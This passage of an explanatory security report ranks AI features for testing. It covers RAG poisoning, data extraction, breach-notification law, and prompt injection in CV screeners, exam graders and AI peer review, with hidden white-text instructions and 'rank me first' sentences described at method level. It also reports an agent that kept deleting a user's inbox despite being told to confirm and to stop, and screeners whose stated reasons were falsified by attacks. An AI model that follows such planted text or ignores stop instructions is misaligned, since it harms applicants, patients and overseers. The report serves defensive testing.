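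A more basic problem is that the early tests left out much of a working pipeline. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 88% of the time in a simple pipeline and 13% once they added splitting and reranking. Splitting can separate the copied question from the false answer, and a reranker scores passages higher when they make sense by themselves. But the researchers then wrote texts that stay persuasive wherever they are split, and the success rate rose to 92%.

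In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited attacker, who could plant only one text of at most 40 tokens per question and had no access to the target system. They trained a small model to write these texts. On questions about Harry Potter, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against a system that split its documents, compared with 54% for the best older method.

| Attack | Pipeline | What the attacker knew | Success |
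|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zou and colleagues | Search only | The exact question | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Nie and colleagues | Search only | The exact question | 88% |
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Nie and colleagues | Splitting and reranking | The exact question | 13% |
| The new attack by Nie and colleagues | Splitting and reranking | The question, and open models similar to the system's | 92% |
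| The new attack by Hu and colleagues | Splitting | The exact question | 88% |

The rows come from different models, documents and questions, so small differences between them mean little. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) gives the same warning about its re-runs of older attacks, which used one planted document per question and a different way of judging success.

The two newest studies also disagree about reranking. Hu and colleagues found that it had little effect on most attacks, and their own attack still succeeded 78% of the time. Nie and colleagues tested it together with splitting, so their drop to 13% doesn't show how much of the protection came from the reranker. A reranker is therefore a poor reason to rank a feature lower.

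All these experiments assume that the planted document is already in the index. In a real attack, three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(document enters the index) × P(search finds it) × P(model follows it).

Poisoning studies set the first probability to 1 and measure the other two. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that many prompt injection studies also assume that the search finds the text. The first probability may be high for a public index built from web pages. But if only two records clerks can add files to a hospital's index, an outsider's chance of success is small, even if the attack often works in the laboratory. The exposure level already records who can add text, so a tester can use it instead of making a separate estimate.

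The attackers also knew what people would ask, but this advantage is limited because anyone can guess that nurses will ask about the dose of a common drug. Rewording the questions reduced the success of older attacks by 40 to 50%, but reduced the success of Hu and colleagues' attack by only 7%.

A poisoned document can cause wrong answers until someone removes it. Suppose readers ask a hospital's policy assistant 400 questions a day, 1% of them concern one drug, and a false dose for that drug stays in the index for 30 days. That one document could affect 120 answers. The damage depends on what readers do with the answers, and it is greater if an answer informs a decision that nobody reviews.

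### What the law adds to the damage

To estimate the damage from extraction, a tester should first count the people the index describes rather than its documents or chunks, because one spreadsheet can list 10,000 patients and a single patient's file can produce 10,000 chunks. The tester should then consider how sensitive the data is, since leaking appointment times does less harm than leaking the same people's HIV results. Legal thresholds come third, because crossing one can sharply increase the cost.

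In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to report every breach of unsecured patient data to the Department of Health and Human Services. According to d3rx's *HIPAA HHS and Media Breach Notification (45 CFR 164.406-408)*, they can include smaller breaches in an annual report, but must report those that affect 500 or more people when they notify the patients, at most 60 days after discovery. The current regulation, in eCFR's *§ 164.408 Notification to the Secretary*, confirms the threshold of "500 or more individuals".

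A separate rule requires notice to the news media within 60 calendar days, a deadline included in the official edition, GPO's *§ 164.408 Notification to the Secretary* (2012). This rule applies only when a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state or smaller area, so a breach that affects exactly 500 people in one state needs a prompt report to the department but no media notice. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* gives the example of a hospital breach affecting 600 patients, 200 each in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The hospital would have to notify the patients and the department, but not the media.

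"Unsecured" roughly means readable by someone without permission. Encrypting the index on disk doesn't protect against extraction, because the assistant shows the attacker readable text.

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its supervisory authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. There is no minimum number of people affected, so a breach of one patient's file can be enough. The GDPR's definition of a breach also covers unlawful alteration of personal data, so poisoning that changes what the system holds about a patient may count.

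The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* explains that only breaches likely to cause a high risk would then need to be reported. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* states that this was not law on 20 August 2026, so 72 hours is still the deadline to plan for. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and Incident Reporting* notes that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, requires a first notice within 24 hours, which the proposal would not change.

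Logs affect how many people an organisation has to notify. If the system records which chunks each question retrieved, investigators can identify the patients whose letters the attacker saw. Without that record, the organisation may have to treat everyone in the index as affected. Dutta and Moharir's low scores for retrieval agents suggest that such gaps are common.

A published severity score doesn't account for which documents a particular system holds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score changes depending on whether the system belongs to a hospital or a toy shop.

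The thresholds reflect the legal cost of a breach, not the harm it does. An index that describes 490 patients falls just below the US threshold, but if it holds their psychiatric notes, it should still rank above one with 510 appointment reminders. It makes sense to judge the harm to people first and then add the cost of notices, investigators and lawyers.

### A small medical index and a large set of manuals

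Suppose a company runs a clinic and also makes industrial pumps. It has two retrieval systems, and neither has a permission filter.

| | Patient letters | Public pump manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| People described | 620, all in one US state | None |
| Who can ask questions | 40 clinic staff | 5,000 technicians and customers |
| Worst extraction | The medical histories of all 620 patients, with notices to the patients, the department and the media | Text that is already on the company's website |
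| Worst poisoning | A false allergy or dose for a patient | A dangerous pressure setting for everyone who asks about one model |

For extraction, the medical index should rank above the manuals, even though there are more than 130 times as many manuals as medical documents. The medical index can expose 620 people and crosses both US thresholds, while the manuals contain nothing secret. The tester should still search a sample of the manuals, because an ingestion program may also have picked up unpublished drafts or service reports with customers' names.

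The clinic's index and the manual index are closer in the damage that poisoning could do. A wrong dose could kill a patient, but a wrong pressure setting could also injure someone, and many more people use the manuals. If customers can upload their own repair notes to the manual index, its exposure is level 3, and the poisoning test may be more urgent there than at the clinic. A tester who gives each index a single damage grade would miss this, so it is better to record the worst extraction and the worst poisoning separately, rank the feature by the worse of the two, and keep both for the test plan.

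The company can also reduce the number of patients a successful attack on the medical index could expose before anyone tests it. If each of four doctors' teams needs only its own patients' letters, the company could split the index into four, each with separate credentials and letters for about 155 patients. One successful extraction would then expose well under 500 people, as long as the four assistants don't share an account that can read all four indexes.

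## Automated decisions that trigger real-world actions

An automated decision is a model output that changes what happens to a person, payment or system without a human deciding the case. When a hospital's policy assistant gives a wrong dose, a nurse still has to act on it, so that output is not an automated decision. A CV screener's output is one if the screener reads a CV and returns a number that a separate program uses to invite the applicant to an interview or send a rejection. The screener may have no tools, memory or secret data, so a ranking based on tools and data would put it at the bottom, even though an attacker could choose who gets an interview by controlling that number.

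### From a submitted document to an action

The person who gains or loses by the decision often supplies the document. As Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, this reverses the usual trust between an assessor and the material under assessment. For a CV, the path has five steps:

1. The applicant uploads a PDF, which may contain white text on a white page or letters too small to see.
2. Software extracts all the text, including the hidden part, and adds it to the job description and the company's instructions.
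3. The model returns a score, a label or a summary.
4. Another program compares this output with a rule, such as a minimum score of 70.
5. That program uses its own credentials to send the invitation or the rejection.

Text planted in the first step takes effect in the last step, even though the model never calls a tool. Similarly, in the Cline incident, a program with more access than the agent used what the agent had written.

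| Submitted document | Model's output | Rule that acts on it | What an attacker could want |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | A score from 0 to 100 | Invite above 70, reject the rest | An interview |
| Insurance claim | "Simple" or "complex" | Pay simple claims below a limit | Payment without questions |
| Supplier's invoice | The amount and the bank account | Pay if the amount matches the order | Payment into another account |
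| Application for credit | A summary of income and debts | Approve above a minimum income | A loan |
| Report about a post | "Breaks the rules" or "allowed" | Remove the post and block repeat offenders | The removal of someone else's account |

Checking the format of the output gives little protection here. Software that accepts only a number from 0 to 100 will stop a screener from leaking data in a link, but it won't stop an attacker who wants a score of 100, because 100 is a valid answer.

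Without any injection, a tester can find out what the output controls by entering a high score and then a low one by hand in a test copy of the system and recording what the software does each time. The tester also records the exact threshold, because its effect depends on the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models score invented CVs and also give a plain yes or no. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that invites everyone above 60 could therefore change who is invited just by switching models.

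### A damage estimate for a CV screener

The estimate for an agent's repeated refunds also works for decisions:

damage = decisions an attacker can influence per day × loss per decision × days until someone notices.

It assumes that every attempt works.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports deliberately hidden text in 2,030 of 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, or about 1%. This is far stronger evidence of real attempts than the incident databases offer for prompt injection in general. But over 90% of the manipulated CVs contained hidden skills or experience and no instructions, a trick some applicants were already using against keyword searches in 2019. Most of these cases are therefore not prompt injection in the strict sense, though they could change the same decision.

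Suppose a company receives 400 applications a day and 1% of them, or four, contain manipulated CVs. Each wrongly invited applicant costs $150 in staff time. The company hires one in 50 of them, and each bad hire costs $20,000, so hiring adds an average of $400 per wrong invitation. Nobody compares the screener's choices with the CVs until a review after 90 days. Apart from the 1%, these figures are invented.

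4 × $550 × 90 = $198,000

Bad hires account for most of the $550, so the tester should ask the personnel department about their cost before refining the other figures. The total is also an upper estimate for this number of attempts. If only one hidden text in ten changed the result, the loss would be about $20,000. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome.

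The three factors affect one another. An attacker who filled all 20 of the company's daily interviews with fake applicants would have more influence, but the interviewers would notice almost at once. If they noticed after two days, the loss would be 20 × $550 × 2 = $22,000, much less than the loss from four fake applicants a day over three months. The tester should look for the combination with the largest product, which may be a small attack that goes unnoticed for a long time.

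Earlier detection can reduce the estimate more than a better model would. Zhang and colleagues built a check that looks for tiny or camouflaged text and uses a model to assess only the suspicious passages. It took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per CV, and roughly 86% of the CVs it flagged had been manipulated. If the company ran such a check daily and it caught every case, the estimate would fall to $2,200. General-purpose injection detectors did much worse. Two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs, probably because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. A company that relies on a general-purpose detector shouldn't assume a short detection time.

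### Small losses that add up

People tend to rank features by the value of a single decision, which can be misleading. These four invented features have similar totals:

| Feature | Decisions influenced per day | Loss per decision | Days until noticed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves business loans | 1 | $250,000 | 1 | $250,000 |
| Screens CVs | 4 | $550 | 90 | $198,000 |
| Approves staff expense receipts | 20 | $40 | 365 | $292,000 |
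| Gives small credits to customers who complain | 3,000 | $2 | 60 | $360,000 |

The $2 credits do the most damage because of their volume. The expense receipts come second because an annual audit is the only check. The loan feature, which would probably worry a manager most, comes third because someone notices a missing quarter of a million dollars by the next day.

The loss per decision should exclude whatever the company can recover. It may be able to recover a payment to an employee, but money sent to a stranger's account is often gone. Time can also make a decision irreversible. Once the company has filled a job, it can't easily make up for having rejected the best applicant.

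### Attackers who help themselves and attackers who harm others

An applicant who hides text in her own CV influences one decision and leaves evidence with her name on it. The company loses some money. If the number of interviews is fixed, another applicant also loses a place, so the four manipulated CVs a day would displace 360 applicants over 90 days. The $198,000 doesn't include the harm to those applicants.

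An attacker who wants to harm a particular person needs a way to get text into that person's case. Reference letters, complaints, product reviews and report forms provide one. If a platform blocks any account after a model upholds three reports against it, a stranger can write those reports, and can do the same to hundreds of accounts. The victims may never learn what the reports contained.

Employees can also manipulate the feature by typing requests into it. In Roy and colleagues' tests, an unauthorised user asked the screener to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist a candidate. The models complied about 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule, and about 6% when it also restricted who could change the rule. The tests also included requests to reject a qualified candidate, which would let a recruiter quietly remove someone he disliked. The researchers leave the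 surrounding application to authenticate users and enforce permissions, for much the same reason that a shop's software should fill in the customer number itself.

The kind of attacker also affects how long detection takes. People who receive an undeserved payment or interview don't complain, so only an audit will find them. Those wrongly rejected sometimes complain, although an applicant who gets a standard rejection has little reason to suspect an attack. As with extraction and poisoning, the tester should estimate the damage from undeserved approvals and the harm to other people separately, then rank the feature by the larger estimate.

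The design of a CV screener can make it easier for one applicant to harm another. If the software puts ten CVs into one prompt and has the model rank them, an instruction in one CV might lower another applicant's rank. Scoring each CV in a separate call prevents this.

### Experiments on CV screening

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the shared-prompt design in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked a model to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, then repeated this with a sentence added to one CV. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first. The table shows how often the altered CV rose by at least one place, over 100 rounds in each setting. In the mixed pools, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years.

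| Who added the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 86.2% | 85.4% | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 59.2% | 79.0% | 13.6% | 49.0% |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 41.0% | 93.2% | 6.8% | 45.6% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker candidate who used the instruction rose by 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates in the pool were equally weak, so rising that far meant overtaking stronger ones.

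The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, because they were competing for the same top places. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it approached zero once about 80% used the trick. This limit applies to rankings. If the rule is a minimum score, one attacker's success doesn't block another's, so attackers can influence more decisions as their number grows.

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more models and more kinds of hidden text. For each of 150 pairings of a LinkedIn profile and a job advertisement, they asked each model to rate the candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. An attack succeeded if it raised the candidate by at least one category. Across the positions in the profile where they placed the text, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 21% with high reasoning.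 Lowering the reasoning setting to save money could therefore make the screener much easier to manipulate.

Success also depended on the content of the hidden text. On GPT-4o Mini, false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time, while hidden keywords succeeded 6.6% of the time. Most real applicants who hide text use it to list skills and experience, so the highest laboratory rates probably overstate how often these attacks succeed now. Those rates show what could happen if applicants changed their method.

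Mu and colleagues tested whether attacks helped clearly unsuitable candidates by looking at pairings that three human assessors had all rejected. The models accepted 5.3% of these candidates without an attack and 42.2% with one. There were only 19 pairings, so the second figure is imprecise, but the increase is large.

Screeners also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. On the same 463 pairings, a small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%, so at least one of them must have been wrong about many candidates. When estimating the damage from an attack, the tester should count only the wrong decisions that the attack adds.

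Defences can also cause wrong decisions. In the same study, a rule in the prompt telling the model to reject cheats lowered the acceptance rate of honest candidates from 46.2% to 33.7%. A company that adopted this rule might reduce the damage from attackers but reject more good applicants than the attackers would have displaced.

Newer models still have this problem. Roy and colleagues placed instructions in CVs and tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Without protection, three of the four often followed the planted instructions. They report that separating the CV from the system's own instructions could reduce compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but Nemotron kept following the planted instructions even when they added a warning to treat the CV only as evidence and marked every gap between words with a special character. They did not test attackers who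 adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke a similar kind of marking with such attacks.

An explanation of the score may not reveal the attack. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision in Roy and colleagues' tests, it also introduced a fault in the stated reasons or the assessment behind them. For example, the model might record a missing qualification as present. Someone who read only the explanation could find it convincing, and would have to check it against the CV to see the error.

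### Exam answers

Exam answers can be processed in the same way as CVs, with a pass mark as the rule that decides the outcome. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction to award the maximum score was added to essays from a national exam, and the grading prompt had no protection. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least two. An increase of that average size could turn many fails into passes, though a student already near the top would gain little.

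*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found that adding simple text to students' answers could raise the grades AI models gave them, even with existing defences in place. The tests used 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and five models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Students usually submit once and never see the grader's prompt, which should make an attack harder. The tests reflected this by requiring the attacker to use the same added text for every question, without knowing the question or the marking scheme. One student who found a text that worked could therefore pass it on to a whole year group, and the number of affected decisions would depend on how far it spread.

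### Hidden instructions in research papers

In June 2025, instructions to AI reviewers were discovered in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review submissions, and some reviewers use a language model to help. The researchers who wrote these manuscripts evidently hoped to influence such a model without the human reviewer noticing. One manuscript had its instruction in white text at the end.

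*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 of the papers with hidden prompts. Ten had prompts for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The prompts in the other three contained a detailed outline of the praise the model should write.

The hidden text proves that people tried this outside a laboratory. It doesn't show that a reviewer gave any of these papers to a model, or that a conference accepted one because of it. Later experiments suggest that the simplest instructions may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test of one such instruction. The model's review included weaknesses despite the request to leave them out. The review was positive, but so was the one the model wrote without the instruction.

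Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same difficulty on a larger scale. He evaluated 1,000 reviews that various models wrote of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Simple injections produced acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so an attack could raise their rates only slightly. Since a high score alone doesn't show that the attack worked, a tester should always run the same document without the injected text too.

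In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), general requests for praise raised ratings only modestly, but a specific request for the top rating led GPT-4o-mini to give nearly 57% of papers 10 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was much less susceptible.

The way a review system passes text between models can also limit the effect of an injected instruction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that an injected instruction only slightly changed the scores of AI Reviewer, a multi-step system, possibly because the model combining the reviews never received the instruction. If so, the software's routing of the text limited the effect, not the model's judgement, and the first reviews could still pass on a bias.

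Removing hidden text would not stop every manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing its evidence. Across three reviewer models, the rewriting succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. A human reader would find no hidden text and might not object to the better writing. The weakness is letting the score decide, so a conference that used it to reject papers automatically would be exposed to both hidden text and rewriting.

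### GDPR Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk list

A dollar estimate of damage can undervalue harm to the person the decision is about. European law provides a way to check the estimate, because legislators have already identified many decisions that can seriously affect people.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruiting without human intervention. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender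 relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't assume that its model falls outside the article just because another program or firm takes the final step.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in education, employment, access to essential services and other fields. These include grading students, filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness.

The obligations for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The postponement does not affect the security ranking, because applicants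 can already hide text in their CVs and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

If a feature falls under Article 22 of the GDPR or Annex III of the EU AI Act but has a low damage estimate, the tester should recheck the loss per decision. The company may have counted the $150 it spent on a wasted interview but left out the harm to the applicant who missed out on the job.

### Where legal category and security damage differ

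A feature's legal category is a poor substitute for a damage estimate, because a legally sensitive feature may be hard to attack, and an attack on a feature that isn't on any legal list may still do great damage.

| Feature | Legal position | Security damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices from supplier companies | Normally outside both Article 22 and Annex III | High if a false invoice can redirect large payments |
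| Detects financial fraud | Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes it | High if injected text can make fraudulent payments look normal |
| Removes reported posts and accounts | Not a category in Annex III, though Article 22 may apply to a serious loss | High if anyone can send many false reports |
| Grades an exam from ticked boxes | High-risk under Annex III | Low for injection, because students can't add text |

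The two differ because the legal rules mainly protect the person whose case the system decides, and in many of these attacks that person is the attacker. A right to contest the decision helps an applicant who is wrongly rejected, and her complaint may reveal the problem sooner, but that right doesn't help expose an applicant who cheated and got the interview.

If a recruiter genuinely makes the final decision, it is no longer based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 may not apply. But having a recruiter decide reduces the damage from an attack only if the recruiter also notices when the score is wrong.

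## When human review or lack of access justifies a low rank

Teams give two main reasons for testing a feature last: a person reviews its output, or the feature has too little access to do much harm. Limited access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but both need checking.

### Four conditions for the lowest rank

A feature may go last if it meets all of these conditions:

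1. It reads only public data or what its user typed.
2. It has no tools.
3. Its output reaches only the person who asked, or a reviewer with authority to stop it.
4. No other system consumes that output.

The first two conditions mean that an attacker finds nothing secret to extract and the model can't act. The third keeps a manipulated answer away from people who didn't ask for it. The fourth rules out features like the CV screener, which has no tools but produces a number that another program acts on. If a feature fails one condition, the tester ranks it by damage like any other, and its rank is not necessarily high.

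A public chatbot that meets all four conditions can rank low even though anyone can type into it, because an attacker who takes control of it gains very little. The tester should still check who can edit the public data it uses, since a customer's comment on a help page could corrupt the answers other users get.

HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, written for companies that pay outsiders to report flaws, uses a similar division. Its example rewards are $500 for getting an assistant to reveal non-sensitive instructions or only the current user's data, and $7,000 for poisoning the assistant's sources so that every user sees malicious or misleading content.

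### An FAQ bot, a drafting tool and a meeting summariser

Consider three invented features that a busy team might want to skip.

| Condition | Public FAQ bot | Internal drafting tool | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only public data or typed text | Yes, published help pages | Yes, the employee's notes | No, it hears confidential discussions |
| Has no tools | Yes | Yes | No, it sends email |
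| Output reaches only the asker or a reviewer | Yes, the visitor | Yes, the employee, who decides whether to use it | No, it goes to everyone invited |
| No other system consumes the output | Yes, if no program processes the transcripts | Yes | No, a task tracker creates tasks from it |
| Rank | Last | Last, if she reads the drafts | By damage, like any other feature |

The drafting tool is a borderline case for a low rank. An employee may paste in a customer's email and ask for a reply, and the email could contain a prompt injection. The tool has no other data to leak, so the worst result is a bad draft, which does no harm if the employee catches it before sending. Justifying a low rank takes much stronger evidence that employees read drafts carefully when the tool drafts replies to patients than when it drafts notices about the car park.

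The meeting summariser fails all four conditions. A guest from another company can put text in front of the model by speaking or typing in the meeting chat. A manipulated summary could record a discount that nobody agreed to and go out under the organiser's name. It could also reveal to the guests what staff discussed before they joined. The company could prevent much of this damage by sending the summary only to the organiser and disconnecting the task tracker. The summariser would still process confidential conversations, so it would probably belong somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

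The summariser's legal category is a poor guide to its rank. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says summarising a meeting is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect in most cases, so the UK rules on automated decision-making (ADM) normally don't cover it.

### What makes a review count

In human review, a person examines an output or proposed action and can stop it before it takes effect. Review justifies a lower rank only if the reviewer meets several conditions.

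The reviewer has to see the action itself and the source it is based on. Someone approving a payment needs the account number the bank will receive and the invoice it came from. The model's explanation can't replace these, because an attack that changes a decision can also falsify the reasons given for it, as Roy and colleagues found with CVs.

The reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to judge the item, and must be free to refuse it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers. A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing 300 items a day has a financial reason not to stop and check one.

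Human review justifies a low rank only if software outside the model holds the action until someone approves it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

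The legal test in the UK is similar. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists four criteria for human review: authority to change the decision, suitable training, attention to the relevant data, and involvement before the organisation applies the decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. This guidance is also a draft, and the law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later this year. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention afterwards, when the affected person asks for a review. An appeal can correct an unfair rejection but not an undeserved payment that nobody contests.

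Employers often believe that they have real human review when they don't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers used automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, since managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the applications marked green, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. An attacker who could lower a rival's score to red would face almost no review, but the same manager might notice an undeserved green.

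### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. The amount measured varies widely between experiments.

The lowest detection rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a test of a coding agent with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the combined rate only to 89.6%.

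Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing user approval with its own automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer logged in to a company's live systems. But the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, because it was the same for early and late requests.

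Anthropic found that people approved 97% of permission requests in real use. This is weaker evidence of careless approval than it looks, since most requests were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people consider a decision carefully when it is infrequent and they understand it.

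Participants reviewed actions more carefully in Yan's own study. A simulated assistant carried out 18 actions in a day of emails and travel, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Among 34 people who had to approve every action, the average participant blocked 59.6% of the seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful, and 88% of participants approved it. They approved 32% of the requests for the other six actions (66 of 204). Even so, about a third let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require. Reviewing all 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds each.

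A second group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Ratings of control did not differ reliably between the groups, so a reviewer's own confidence is poor evidence that the review works. Yan's sample was small, and recruitment for the second group continued after random assignment ended, so the exact difference between the groups is uncertain.

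Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and the researchers set its error rate, so these figures don't predict mistakes in a real clinic.

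For drafting tools, the most relevant experiment is by Biro and colleagues. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics adds that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The physicians missed these errors even though they had the knowledge and authority to review the replies and could see the full text.

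Frequent refusals of AI advice don't prove good judgement either, because people also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Hospital records give a more favourable picture of review than the experiment with physicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom adopted AI drafts and almost always edited them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a usage rate of 19.4% in the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York. However, the system also wrote drafts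 for messages that nobody answered, about 80% of the total, so the low rate doesn't mean that staff read and rejected the other drafts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. These studies show clinicians using their own judgement, but they didn't measure how many planted errors clinicians would catch.

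The effort of checking may explain part of the variation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that adding explanations doesn't consistently help.

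Human review can therefore be more effective when reviewers have fewer actions to approve. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* recommends sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the model's confidence score, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Someone who approves three supplier payments a day is more likely to read each invoice than someone who also approves 200 calendar changes.

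### Checking the review from its logs

Reviewers, tasks and screens differ too much for a tester to copy any of these percentages into a ranking. The tester can instead measure the organisation's own reviewers, mostly from records the approval system already keeps.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Compare the time of each approval with the time the action took effect | Some actions came first |
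| Refusal rate | Count refusals and changes, by reviewer and by type of item | A reviewer has refused nothing in months |
| Reasons | Read a sample of the recorded refusals | No reasons, or the same words every time |
| Time per item | Take the median, and compare the start of a shift with its end | Approvals faster than anyone could read the item |
| Source opened | See whether the reviewer opened the invoice, CV or email behind the item | Reviewers open only the high-scoring cases |
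| Seeded errors | Add known mistakes and count how many the reviewer stops | Reviewers miss many, or miss more late in the day |

If 3% of items are bad, a reviewer who refuses 3% may be catching all of them or refusing at random, so the refusal rate alone can be hard to interpret. A rate of zero over thousands of varied items is more informative. According to Data Protection Report (2019), UK and European regulators had advised by 2019 that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

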